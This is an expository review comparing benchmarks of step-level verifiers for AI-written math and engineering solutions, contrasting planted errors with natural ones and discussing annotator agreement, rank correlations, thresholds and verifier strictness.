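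Three experts read each solution. If they didn't all give the same label, a fourth read it, and then a fifth if there were still not three matching labels. Suppose the first three votes on the cosine solution had been 2, 2 and 3. A fourth vote for 2 would settle the label. If the fourth and fifth votes were 3 and −1, no label would have three votes, and the solution would be thrown out. About 30% of solutions were thrown out for this reason or because they failed a final consistency check. Of the 3,400 that remained, 2,221 were flawed and 1,179 were correct.

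Many first errors come early, often in steps 0 to 3 in GSM8K and MATH and steps 1 to 5 in the harder parts. Planted errors in PRMBench tend to come later, partly because its solutions are longer.

### Right answers with wrong steps

A solution can contain a false step and still reach the right answer. In step 2, the cosine solution used the false identity $\cos\theta = \cos(180^\circ - \theta)$ to get from 208° to 28°. If it had then used the same identity to get from 28° to 152°, the two sign errors would have cancelled and the solution would have reached the correct answer, 152, but its first error would still have been in step 2.

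ProcessBench contains many such solutions, because Zheng and colleagues had experts read the right-answer half as carefully as the rest:

| Part of ProcessBench | Solutions with a right final answer | Of these, with a wrong step | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

The share rises with difficulty for all of the generators, and no single model stands out as much worse than the others.

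A test that takes its labels from final answers would record all 521 of these solutions as correct. On Omni-MATH, a perfect verifier would reject the 259 flawed solutions among the 500 with right answers, and the test would count each rejection as a false alarm. The verifier would accept only 48.2% of the 500, and its F1 would be only 65 even with full credit on the solutions with wrong answers. A program that ignored the steps, solved each problem correctly and compared answers would score 100. Such a test measures how well a verifier solves problems, not how well it checks arguments.

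Some of the 259 may lack a justification rather than contain a false statement, since either can count as an error. The percentages cover only the solutions on which three experts agreed. Experts agreed less readily on flawed solutions than on correct ones, so the discarded solutions were probably flawed more often than those kept, and the true percentages may be higher.

An earlier dataset shows the same effect more strongly. For *CHAMP*, Mao, Kim and Zhou (2024) took 270 problems from a book on competition mathematics, collected two model solutions to each, and themselves marked the first wrong passage, if any, in each of the 540 solutions. The solutions came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Google's PaLM 2 Medium. When GPT-4 Turbo received only the problem, it gave the right answer 56.7% of the time but a fully correct solution only 22.4% of the time. On the 67 problems it was assigned,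 that is 38 right answers, 23 of them from solutions with a wrong step.

Guessing probably explains part of this. Mao and colleagues rewrote many proof problems to ask for an answer, for example by turning "prove that there are no positive integer solutions" into "find all positive integer solutions". Such answers are easy to guess but hard to justify. Always giving the most common answer of the right type would score 33.0% on their problems.

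Newer generators make these errors too. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) studied 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard exam questions. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 (about 16%) contained an error. This is much lower than the figure for Omni-MATH, but it doesn't show that models have become more careful, because the subject is different and Yeadon and colleagues did not count a plausible claim as an error just for lacking support.

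### Labelling proofs

Other natural-error benchmarks preceded ProcessBench. MR-GSM8K, which Zeng and colleagues published in 2023, has human labels on the steps of model solutions to GSM8K problems. MR-Ben followed in 2024 with questions from somewhat harder sources. Pandit and colleagues consider the questions in both easy and the models that wrote the solutions weak, so they designed Hard2Verify with harder questions and stronger models.

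Pandit and colleagues took 80 problems from ten recent olympiad sources, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam competition, and gave each to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They asked each model to write a rigorous proof and mark off its steps. After removing badly formed responses and some with a few long, dense steps, they had 200 solutions with 1,860 steps. Open-ended problems account for 78.5% of the solutions, so the annotators usually had no short answer to compare.

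Labelling the whole set took 510 hours, with each solution taking an average of 90 minutes to grade and 63 minutes to review. Of the 52 annotators, 35 had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. Each solution went through an initial annotation and three rounds of review. Annotators had the official solution and could use the internet, Python, Mathematica and language models. The use of language models is a slight worry, because an annotator who consults one may miss the same errors as the verifiers under test.

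The annotators marked 780 steps as wrong, an average of about five for each of the 158 flawed solutions. The strict rule counts steps that rest on an earlier mistake as wrong, so many of the 780 follow from an earlier error in the same solution. The average therefore doesn't measure how many separate mistakes the generators made.

Some of the errors are hard to spot because each line looks reasonable. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equality holds at a single point and then treated it as a polynomial identity, which would have to hold everywhere. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases and overlooked one.

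Missing cases are hard to label as first errors because the mistake is something the solution leaves out. By Pandit and colleagues' convention, the annotator marks the step that states an intermediate result if that result ignores a case, and the last step if the whole proof ignores one. A verifier that flags an earlier step, where the proof sets out its incomplete list of cases, has arguably found the same flaw but gets no credit on the first-error task.

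### How often do annotators disagree?

ProcessBench is unusual in having published agreement rates for its labels. The table gives them for the solutions that Zheng and colleagues kept.

| Part of ProcessBench | Flawed solutions: first three experts agreed | Flawed solutions: five experts needed | Correct solutions: first three experts agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 12.1% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 16.2% | 91.9% |
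| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 23.1% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 26.6% | 80.1% |

These rates overstate how often the experts agreed because they leave out the discarded solutions. Averaged over the whole benchmark, the first three experts agreed on about 66% of the solutions that were kept. If 30% of all solutions were discarded, they agreed on only about 46% of all the solutions they read.

Annotators agree less on flawed solutions partly because all three must pick the same step out of several, whereas there is only one way to call a solution correct. In a small pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators independently read 18 physics solutions. Pairs agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step, or 64% if a difference of one step was allowed. The sample is tiny and the subject is physics, but the results suggest that readers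 disagree much more about where an error is than about whether there is one. The results also lend some support to Tang and colleagues' decision to accept a verdict one step away from the label.

In their discussions, Yeadon and colleagues disagreed most about exploratory reasoning, where a model tries an approach and abandons it. They decided that a dead end is not an error, but a false claim made along the way is. Rules like this matter more as models write out more of their search.

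The ProcessBench rates also give a rough estimate of how well a human expert would score. One expert dissented when three out of four agreed, and two dissented when three out of five agreed. Given these dissents, the average expert matched the final label on about 83% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions. This figure overstates how well an expert would score, since each expert's vote helped decide the label. A verifier with a catch rate above 83% on Omni-MATH agrees with the panel more often than the average panel member did, so differences between verifiers above that level may have little to do with skill at finding errors.

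Agreement among the experts doesn't guarantee that a label is right, either, because they all had the same reference solution and a mistake in it could mislead them all. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that reasoning errors in GSM8K reappear in later benchmarks that build on it. Yeadon and colleagues examined 99 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and judged the official answer wrong or unphysical in 16 of them. Neither finding gives an error rate for ProcessBench, but Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some of its labels may be wrong, especially on the olympiad problems.

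*ProcessBench* discarded solutions that the experts had judged fully correct but whose final answer differed from the reference, which could hide this kind of fault. Usually the experts will have missed an error, but sometimes the reference answer may be wrong, and then the filter removes a correct solution. The effect on ProcessBench is small because the filter affected fewer than 1% of its solutions. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark for scientific and logical reasoning, applies the same filter.

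### What the discarded cases do to the test

The disputed solutions are a bigger concern. Zheng and colleagues ended up with 3,400 solutions at a discard rate of 30%, so they must have thrown out about 1,450. They note that these may come from particularly hard problems, which would bias the mix of problems. Discarding them has probably changed the mix of errors too, because an error that spreads over several steps, or a gap that some readers would accept, is less likely to get three matching votes than a wrong subtraction.

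The natural errors in ProcessBench are the ones that experts could locate consistently, but verifiers in use will also have to handle errors that are harder to locate. This selection makes ProcessBench more like a planted-error benchmark, where the intended error has a definite location from the start. If a verifier does equally well on both, part of the reason may be that neither includes many errors whose location is disputed.

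Keeping the disputed cases means that somebody must decide them. Yeadon and colleagues combined labels from physicists with labels from a debate between two language models. When both sides named a step, they chose the same one only 51.4% of the time. The lead author resolved the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. The most interesting cases in the study are the 24 solutions with a right answer and a wrong step, and he set the label himself for 16 of them.

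### Old generators

Natural errors also become outdated as models change. *OPV* (2025), a paper on verifying long solutions, criticises ProcessBench because the models that generated its solutions don't reason at length before answering. According to the paper, such models tend to make elementary mistakes, while newer reasoning models make subtler ones. Most of the reasoning models tested in the paper scored an F1 above 90 at detecting whether a ProcessBench solution contained an error, although this score doesn't measure whether they located it.

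Hand labelling is slow, which makes it hard to keep up with new models. Each solution in Hard2Verify took about two and a half hours of expert time, and newer models have since replaced the 2025 models that wrote the solutions. The planted-error benchmarks are also dated, though less obviously. PRMBench and C2-Faith plant their errors in solutions from PRM800K, which were written by a 2023 model. PRMBench and Hard2Verify therefore differ in their problems and have generators two years apart, in addition to differing in the origin of their errors.

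## Do verifiers rank differently on planted-error and natural-error benchmarks?

At least ten verifiers have scores on both PRMBench, where nearly all the errors are planted, and ProcessBench, where they are natural. These verifiers rank in a broadly similar order on both. Most of the disagreement comes from olympiad problems and from how researchers ran the tests, so it is weak evidence that planting errors changes the ranking.

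| Verifier | Kind | PRMBench, PRMScore | ProcessBench, average F1 | ProcessBench, MATH F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Critic | 68.8 | 87.9 | 88.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 68.2 | 78.3 | – |
| GPT-4o | Critic | 66.8 | 61.9 | 63.6 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | PRM | 65.1 | 42.1 | 53.6 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Critic | 63.6 | 71.5 | 78.7 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | PRM | 61.1 | 36.4 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | Critic | 57.4 | 45.5 | 52.1 |
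| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | PRM | 54.4 | 28.4 | 33.4 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | PRM | 54.2 | 26.6 | 33.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | PRM | 47.0 | 31.5 | 29.5 |

The PRMScores come from Song and colleagues. The F1 scores come from Zheng and colleagues, except the 78.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model released after ProcessBench. Pandit and colleagues report that figure, but only as an average.

Most of the model versions match, but two are less certain. Zheng and colleagues tested the Instruct version of Qwen2.5-Math-72B. Song and colleagues omit "Instruct" from the name, but they prompted the model as a critic, so it was probably the same version. Zheng and colleagues specify the August 2024 release of GPT-4o, while Song and colleagues list only "GPT-4o". To save money, Song and colleagues ran o1-mini on only 394 of the 6,216 items.

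Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders agree. It is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of verifiers and $d$ is the difference between a verifier's two ranks. For the eight open models in the table, the squared differences add up to 16, so $\rho = 1 - 96/504 \approx 0.81$. Adding GPT-4o and o1-mini raises it to 0.88.

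With only eight verifiers, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to above 0.95. The verifiers are also not independent, since the two Skywork PRMs come from one developer and the two RLHFlow PRMs roughly follow Math-Shepherd's training method.

Within a single study, two PRMs also rank in the same order on both benchmarks. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) compares PRMs trained on different kinds of step label. The PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels averages an F1 of 27.7 on ProcessBench, while one trained on an alternative called PAV averages 36.6 and also does better on PRMBench.

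### Skywork-PRM-7B and QwQ

The most striking reversal in the table is between Skywork-PRM-7B and QwQ-32B-Preview. Skywork leads by 1.5 points on PRMBench, but QwQ leads by 29.4 points on ProcessBench.

Skywork's lead over QwQ on PRMBench is small enough that prompting could explain it. GPT-4o's score moved by 1.3 points when Song and colleagues put two worked examples in its prompt instead of none. Much of Skywork's lead also comes from the circular-reasoning category, where it scores 62.8 to QwQ's 55.6 and where the altered steps need not be false. On the four categories that Song and colleagues group as "soundness" (false claims, contradictions, misapplied rules and overconfident errors), Skywork averages 68.5 and QwQ 68.2.

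QwQ's lead on ProcessBench depends heavily on how many times it is run on each solution. Zheng and colleagues ran the open critic models eight times per solution and took the most common verdict. In their single-run results with greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely next word, QwQ's average falls from 71.5 to 49.1.

| Part of ProcessBench | Skywork-PRM-7B | QwQ, single run | QwQ, vote of eight |
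|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 70.8 | 70.9 | 88.0 |
| MATH | 53.6 | 56.3 | 78.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 22.9 | 34.6 | 57.8 |
| Omni-MATH | 21.0 | 34.6 | 61.3 |

Song and colleagues describe no vote in their setup, so the single run is probably the fairer comparison. In that run, the two verifiers score nearly the same on GSM8K and MATH, much as they do on PRMBench, and QwQ is clearly ahead only on the olympiad problems. Skywork's threshold doesn't explain that lead, because choosing the best threshold for each part would raise Skywork's average by less than two points, to 43.9.

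Voting helps QwQ far more than it helps most critics. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, for example, gains less than three points. On MATH, voting raised both QwQ's catch rate (from 58.6% to 78.1%) and its acceptance rate (from 54.2% to 79.3%). A likely reason is that many single runs ended without a usable verdict, which would lower both rates.

### Agreement is much weaker on olympiad problems

PRMBench builds on solutions to problems from the MATH dataset, so the MATH part of ProcessBench is closest to it in difficulty. The table shows the rank correlation between PRMScore and the score on each part of ProcessBench. It leaves out Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B because that model's scores on the separate parts are missing.

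| Part of ProcessBench | Seven open verifiers | With GPT-4o and o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| MATH | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| OlympiadBench | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Omni-MATH | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Average of all four | 0.71 | 0.83 |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B would almost certainly come first or second on MATH. That would put the correlation for all eight open models at 0.93 or 0.88, compared with 0.81 for the average F1.

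The rise from 0.71 to 0.89 is weak evidence because it depends on a few close pairs. For instance, Qwen2.5-Math-72B is 3.4 points ahead of Skywork-PRM-7B on average but 1.5 points behind on MATH. The larger contrast with the olympiad parts suggests that a ranking on planted errors carries over reasonably well to natural errors in problems of similar difficulty, and less well to natural errors in harder problems.

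Math-Shepherd accounts for much of the contrast. It ranks last on MATH but third of the seven on both olympiad parts. Its F1 is lower on the olympiad parts than on MATH, but the other PRMs' scores fall further because they start rejecting correct solutions. On OlympiadBench, Math-Shepherd still accepts 71.1% of correct solutions, while Skywork-PRM-7B accepts 31.9% and the RLHFlow models accept about half.

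Some of the difference in ranking comes from the choice of thresholds. Choosing the Skywork thresholds for OlympiadBench instead of GSM8K raises the correlation on OlympiadBench from 0.32 to 0.54. The same change does not affect the ranking on Omni-MATH.

The olympiad sets have harder problems, and their solutions also come from stronger models on average, because Zheng and colleagues removed the weakest generators from those sets.

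Song and colleagues compared PRMScore with how well PRMs choose among natural solutions, and found no agreement between the two rankings. QwQ wrote eight solutions to each problem, and each PRM chose the one with the highest product of step scores. Averaged over MATH and OlympiadBench, the seven PRMs chose a solution with the right answer between 72.7% and 75.1% of the time. The rank agreement with PRMScore was −0.05 on Somers' D, which runs from −1 to 1. Math-Shepherd had the lowest PRMScore of the seven but was second best at choosing solutions.

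Song and colleagues conclude that PRMs can select right answers while failing to notice wrong steps. That may be true, but the seven PRMs' scores span only 2.4 points, so their order is largely due to chance. One would expect a near-zero correlation if the PRMs were about equally good at this task.

### Why the raw gaps do not measure the effect of planting

QwQ scores 7.9 points higher on ProcessBench than on PRMBench, and Skywork-PRM-7B scores 23.0 points lower. The two benchmarks differ in at least five ways besides error type, so these gaps don't establish that natural errors are a little easier than planted ones for QwQ and much harder for Skywork.

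The first is the metric. The ten verifiers' scores span about 22 points on PRMBench and 61 on ProcessBench, partly because PRMScore gives a lot of credit for accepting correct steps. ReasonEval-7B flags only 21.2% of the wrong steps in PRMBench, while ReasonEval-34B flags 48.4%. Their PRMScores are nearly the same, at 60.1 and 60.5, because the smaller model accepts more of the correct steps. On ProcessBench, a verifier that missed four in five errors could not get an F1 above about 33.

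Thresholds also differ, and they can change a score a lot. Song and colleagues' main results give Skywork-PRM-7B a PRMScore of 65.1, but another comparison in the same paper gives it 36.2. In that comparison, the model accepts only 30.1% of correct steps and flags 79.7% of wrong ones, which is consistent with the lower score. The most likely explanation for the gap is a difference in thresholds. Using 36.2 instead of 65.1 would lower the correlation for the eight open models from 0.81 to 0.64.

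ProcessBench scores don't all follow one rule either. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) sets thresholds on the MATH part instead of GSM8K.

A verifier has more chances to raise a false alarm in a longer solution. Suppose it wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, independently of one another. It would then accept 70% of correct solutions with seven steps, about the average length in ProcessBench, but only 51% of those with 13, about the average in PRMBench. PRMScore counts steps separately, so it doesn't penalise long solutions in this way.

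Length also affects where errors occur. Song and colleagues found that PRMs, including Math-Shepherd and ReasonEval-7B, recognise wrong steps better when they come later in a solution, while proprietary critics perform about the same wherever the wrong step occurs. Errors come later in PRMBench than in ProcessBench, which may help PRMs relative to critics.

How a benchmark defines an error has a large effect on some scores but little effect on the ranking. On PRMBench, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B averages 73.9 on soundness but 54.6 on redundant and circular steps, where it ranks fourth among the eight open models. Ranking the eight on the soundness categories alone would give the same order as the full benchmark, except for a tie between the two RLHFlow models.

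Finally, the benchmarks use different problems, and some verifiers may have been trained on those in PRMBench. Pisano and Navigli left PRMs trained on PRM800K out of their PRMBench comparison because PRMBench is built from that dataset. Training on PRM800K does not guarantee a good score, however, since Llemma-PRM800k-7B gets only 52.0.

### Hard2Verify as a control

Comparing ProcessBench with Hard2Verify gives some idea of how much these other differences matter. Both contain natural errors, and both ask for the first wrong step, so planting can't explain a difference between them. Pandit and colleagues tested seven verifiers on Hard2Verify that also have ProcessBench scores:

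| Verifier | ProcessBench F1 | Hard2Verify F1 | Hard2Verify catch rate | Hard2Verify acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 | 28.0 | 55.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61.2 | 16.4 | 10.1 | 42.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 58.0 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 97.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 52.2 | 18.9 | 10.8 | 76.2 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 8.4 | 5.5 | 17.6 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 36.4 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 11.8 |
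| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 32.6 | 16.0 | 9.5 | 50.0 |

Every verifier loses at least 16 points, and the best one loses 41. The result for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B is based on few correct solutions. Its rates are consistent with accepting 10 of 18 correct solutions and locating 23 of 82 errors, so Pandit and colleagues probably left out the 100 solutions they used to tune the threshold. But the drop is too large to be explained by chance on those 18, because the PRM's F1 would be only about 44 even if it had accepted all of them.

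The order also changes between the two natural-error benchmarks. Their rank correlation for these seven verifiers is 0.46, lower than the 0.81 between PRMBench and ProcessBench. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct causes much of the disagreement by passing almost everything on Hard2Verify, and without it the correlation is 0.77. The two comparisons use small sets of verifiers that only partly overlap, so their correlations are not strictly comparable. Still, the ranking doesn't seem to change any more between planted and natural errors than between one set of natural errors and another.

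Compared with ProcessBench, Hard2Verify has harder problems, stronger generators, and stricter annotation rules, and most of its solutions are proofs. Within ProcessBench, Skywork-PRM-7B's score falls from 70.8 on GSM8K to 21.0 on the harder Omni-MATH problems.

Pandit and colleagues gave the same problems to three generators, which allows a more direct look at generator strength. They used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 as verifiers. All three verifiers flagged wrong steps most often in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest generator, which produced 4 fully correct solutions out of 72. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged them least often in solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

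This suggests that stronger models make errors that are harder to detect, but the labelling rule may exaggerate the effect. Steps that rest on an earlier mistake count as wrong, so a weak generator that makes a blatant mistake early produces a long run of wrong steps. A verifier that spots the mistake then gets credit for flagging all of them. Comparing how often verifiers catch the first error in each generator's solutions would avoid this problem.

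### Accepting too much and rejecting too much

The rates in the Hard2Verify table show that verifiers can fail in opposite ways. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, distinguish three kinds of mistake. A verifier can be under-critical and pass a flawed solution, be over-critical and reject a correct one, or reject a flawed solution but name the wrong step. They use "strictness" to mean a verifier's overall tendency to reject steps.

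Two examples come from Qwen3-8B, a small open critic model. In one solution, a step simplifies $(x - 16 + 100) - 25$ to $x + 44$. The critic repeats the working and accepts the step, although the answer should be $x + 59$. In another, a step correctly takes a rectangle in a diagram to be 4 yards by 5 yards. The critic rejects the step on the grounds that the dimensions are unclearly labelled. In both cases, the explanation looks like a justification for a verdict the model had already reached.

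Zhou and colleagues tested this idea by changing the model's internal state just before it assessed a step. Critics usually write one paragraph per step, so the blank line before each paragraph is a natural place to intervene. The researchers took flawed solutions that the critic sometimes passed and sometimes rejected at the right step when it read them repeatedly. They recorded the internal state at the relevant blank line and subtracted the average for wrongly accepted steps from the average for rightly rejected ones:

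$$d_{\text{strict}} = \bar{h}_{\text{rejected}} - \bar{h}_{\text{accepted}}.$$

Adding a multiple of $d_{\text{strict}}$ to the state at every blank line made the critic stricter. On the MATH part of ProcessBench, the most effective setting reduced under-critical mistakes by 33.3%. A similar vector built from correct solutions made the critic more lenient and reduced over-critical mistakes by 56.5%.

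A stricter critic also rejects more correct solutions, and a more lenient one misses more errors. To limit these mistakes, Zhou and colleagues trained a small classifier to estimate from the critic's internal state whether a solution was correct, and used the estimate to choose whether to make the critic stricter or more lenient. They did not alter the state where it already pointed in the right direction. This method, VerifySteer, raised the average F1 of Qwen3-8B on ProcessBench from 69.9 to 72.3. On Hard2Verify, it raised the F1 of FARE-20B, a critic fine-tuned for evaluation, from 41.5 to 51.1.

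Prompts have a similar effect. With a standard prompt, Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode caught 12.8% of the errors in Hard2Verify and accepted 94.0% of the correct solutions. With a prompt that told it to be more critical, it caught 18.0% of the errors and accepted 78.6% of the correct solutions, which raised its F1 from 22.4 to 29.1.

A verifier's score reflects how readily it flags errors as well as how well it finds them. This affects any comparison between planted and natural errors, because the strictness that suits one benchmark may not suit another. Pandit and colleagues found that weak critics on Hard2Verify fail mostly by accepting nearly every step, whereas Skywork-PRM-7B rejects most of the correct solutions there. PRMBench has very few fully correct solutions, so it can hardly be used to measure how often a verifier wrongly rejects one.

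### Scores for newer verifiers

The scores in the first table date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models are much less likely to have scores on more than one of the benchmarks. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026), a survey that collects published results, lists scores for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on Hard2Verify but not on ProcessBench or PRMBench. It lists scores for GPT-4o on ProcessBench and PRMBench but not on Hard2Verify.

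Hard2Verify has the most results for recent models. In Pandit and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 had the highest F1 on the first-error task, at 69.7, or 75.7 when it judged every step. The open model gpt-oss-120B was next with 60.6, followed by GPT-5-Mini with 60.0. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 39.3, barely more than the best PRM. These are 2025 models, and later work uses newer ones. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), for example, uses GPT-5.4-mini as its verifier on Hard2Verify.

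On ProcessBench, Zhou and colleagues report an average F1 of 71.6 for Qwen3-14B, about the same as QwQ-32B-Preview, which is more than twice the size and was scored with voting. On PRMBench, the best models that Song and colleagues tested were o1-mini and an experimental Gemini 2.0 reasoning model, which both scored 68.8. Three volunteers with bachelor's degrees or equivalent qualifications scored 83.8 on a sample of 450 items.

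Small differences between these scores mean little, because separate studies can report very different scores for the same model. Pandit and colleagues report an F1 of 34.3 for Qwen3-8B on Hard2Verify, whereas Zhou and colleagues report 22.4 or 29.1, depending on the prompt.

*LeanPRM* (2026) comes closer to a common test. It uses all three benchmarks, and its evaluation includes Claude models and GPT-5.6 Sol. It scores PRMBench by how often a verifier correctly identifies the first error, so its results can't be added to a table of PRMScores. But this measure is much closer to ProcessBench's catch rate than PRMScore is. Using it removes one obstacle to comparing planted and natural errors, though the differences in problems, solution length and generators would remain.

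## What happens when one study gives the same verifier both kinds of error?

Separate benchmarks differ in their problems, metrics and thresholds, as well as in where their errors come from. A study can remove some of these differences by giving one verifier both planted and natural errors and scoring it the same way on both. Existing studies allow this comparison for mathematics, engineering, logic puzzles and commonsense questions. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) used both inserted and naturally occurring bugs in computer code.

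Even when the verifier is the same, the two sets of errors can differ in who wrote the solutions, what kinds of mistake they contain, how many steps are wrong and who assigned the labels.

### Six types of error in MATH solutions

Li, Luo and Du (2024), in *FG-PRM*, used mathematics problems for both sets. They sort errors, which they call hallucinations, into six types. The table shortens their example of each type and gives the score of their verifier, also called FG-PRM, on planted errors of that type.

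| Type | Example | F1 on planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Context inconsistency | The problem has someone give away 2 apples, and the solution uses 3 | 0.488 |
| Logical inconsistency | The solution states that a week has 7 days, then multiplies 24 hours by 6 | 0.549 |
| Instruction inconsistency | The problem asks for a fraction, and the solution gives 0.25 | 0.529 |
| Calculation error | $2 \times (4 + 3) = 16$ | 0.398 |
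| Factual inconsistency | The capital of Australia is Sydney | 0.422 |
| Fabrication | Atlantis has about 1.2 million inhabitants | 0.608 |

Li and colleagues planted these errors in two stages. First, they had a language model decide which steps of a correct solution could contain each type of error. A calculation error needs a step with a calculation, for example, and a factual inconsistency needs a step that mentions a real-world fact. Then they gave Llama-3-70B the problem and the correct steps up to the chosen point, and told it to write the next step with an error of the required type. The prompt included instructions for that type and two worked examples. They made 12,000 altered solutions from about 800 MATH solutions and set aside 5% of the altered ones, or about 600, for testing.

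The natural errors came from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo), which wrote step-by-step solutions to MATH problems. Annotators then labelled the steps with the same six types until there were 50 solutions for each type. The first version of the paper describes the annotators as three graduate students who agreed with one another 79% of the time. A later version describes them as five experts in language processing and adds that every selected solution had at least one step of the target type.

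For each type, a verifier had to pick out the steps that contained it. The score is the textbook F1, averaged over the six types:

| Verifier | Planted errors | Natural errors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.513 | 0.531 | +0.018 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.490 | 0.503 | +0.013 |
| FG-PRM | 0.499 | 0.484 | −0.015 |

Two of the three verifiers did slightly better on natural errors, and one did slightly worse. None of these differences means much, because if each natural solution contains about one wrong step of its type, chance alone could move the average for natural errors by roughly 0.05 in either direction.

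FG-PRM is the only verifier that did worse on natural errors, and also the only one with a clear advantage on the planted ones. It consists of six small PRMs, one per error type, which Li and colleagues trained on errors planted by the same procedure as those in the test. They made about 15 altered versions of each original solution. If they split the training and test data randomly, FG-PRM had probably been trained on other altered versions of nearly every solution in the planted test. It's a little surprising that its score on ChatGPT's solutions was only 0.015 lower.

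ChatGPT has the highest natural-error score in the table, even though the errors were its own and a model might be expected to overlook the mistakes it tends to make. These are on-policy errors, meaning mistakes made by the same model that must now detect them, or by a close relative.

This test could still hide a real gap. A verifier that notices a wrong step but calls it a logical inconsistency when the label is "calculation error" gets no credit for noticing. Confusion between types lowers the scores on both sets and may hide a difference in how easily verifiers notice the errors. The planted labels are also less certain than the human ones, because they record the type of error that Llama-3-70B was told to make. Whenever the model failed to make that error, a verifier that answered correctly lost credit, which would make planted errors look harder than they are.

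The equal weighting of the six types matters more, because some planted errors were much easier to find than others. Claude 3 Haiku found 99% of the planted fabrications but only 33% of the planted calculation errors. The fabrication prompt told Llama-3-70B to invent things like historical treaties, research institutes and survey results, which tend to stand out in a solution to a mathematics problem. Real solutions contain far more calculation errors than fabrications, but Li and colleagues collected 50 natural solutions of each type. Their result therefore compares planted and natural errors matched by type. If they had sampled ChatGPT's errors in their natural proportions, Claude 3 Haiku would probably have scored lower on the natural set, because more of the errors would have been calculation errors.

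### Planted defects in engineering solutions

The engineering study uses much newer models. In *ENGTRACE*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of engineering problems, which combine physical formulas with long calculations, and an evaluator that scores models' solutions mostly by automatic checks. While validating the evaluator, they also tested how well language models judge the steps of such solutions. The judges received the steps of a reference solution along with the solution to check, which is more help than a verifier gets in ProcessBench.

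Five models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Llama 3.1 70B, each solved 60 problems. Three experts in the relevant branch of engineering labelled every step of the 300 solutions and settled 255 disputed steps in a later blind review. The experts marked 178 steps as wrong in solutions with correct final answers. All but three of these were calculation errors, and some were tiny. For example, one solution gives $0.92979^{2/3}$ as 0.95300 instead of 0.95263.

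Only three other errors occurred behind correct answers, so there was little evidence of whether the judges could recognise a misused concept. Gull and colleagues therefore planted one defect in each of 120 clean solutions. In 60, they changed one digit of an intermediate value. In the other 60, they misstated a rule, criterion or formula but left every number unchanged. In the cosine solution from ProcessBench, a conceptual defect of this kind would be to call cosine an *odd* function in step 3 but still replace $\cos(-28^\circ)$ with $\cos 28^\circ$.

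Each judge saw the altered step and, separately, the original version of the same step. It got credit only if it flagged the altered step and passed the original, so a judge that flagged every step would get no credit.

None of the four judges labelled more than about a third of the 60 conceptual defects as errors. The judges could also choose the label "Other", meant for irrelevant, nonsensical or badly formatted steps. If that label also counts as detecting a defect, the best result rises to 33 of 60.

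Judges did worse on natural errors. In a related test, Gull and colleagues found that each judge caught 3% to 10% of the incorrect steps it was asked about, excluding solutions by Llama 3.1 70B. By comparison, judges caught up to a third of the planted conceptual errors.

The two figures cover very different steps, so they don't by themselves show a large gap in favour of planted errors. In the system that produced the 90% to 97% range, a program first tried to match each step of a solution to the reference by comparing numbers and wording. Judges saw only the steps that the program couldn't match, and only from solutions that had a correct answer but matched fewer than 80% of the reference steps, or from a random fifth of the solutions with wrong answers. The judges in this system were GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the four that read the planted defects included GPT-5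 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro.

The exclusion of Llama 3.1 70B also matters, because it is the oldest of the five generators and probably the weakest, and the judges presumably caught more of its errors. This would fit Hard2Verify, where verifiers flagged wrong steps most often in solutions by the weakest generator.

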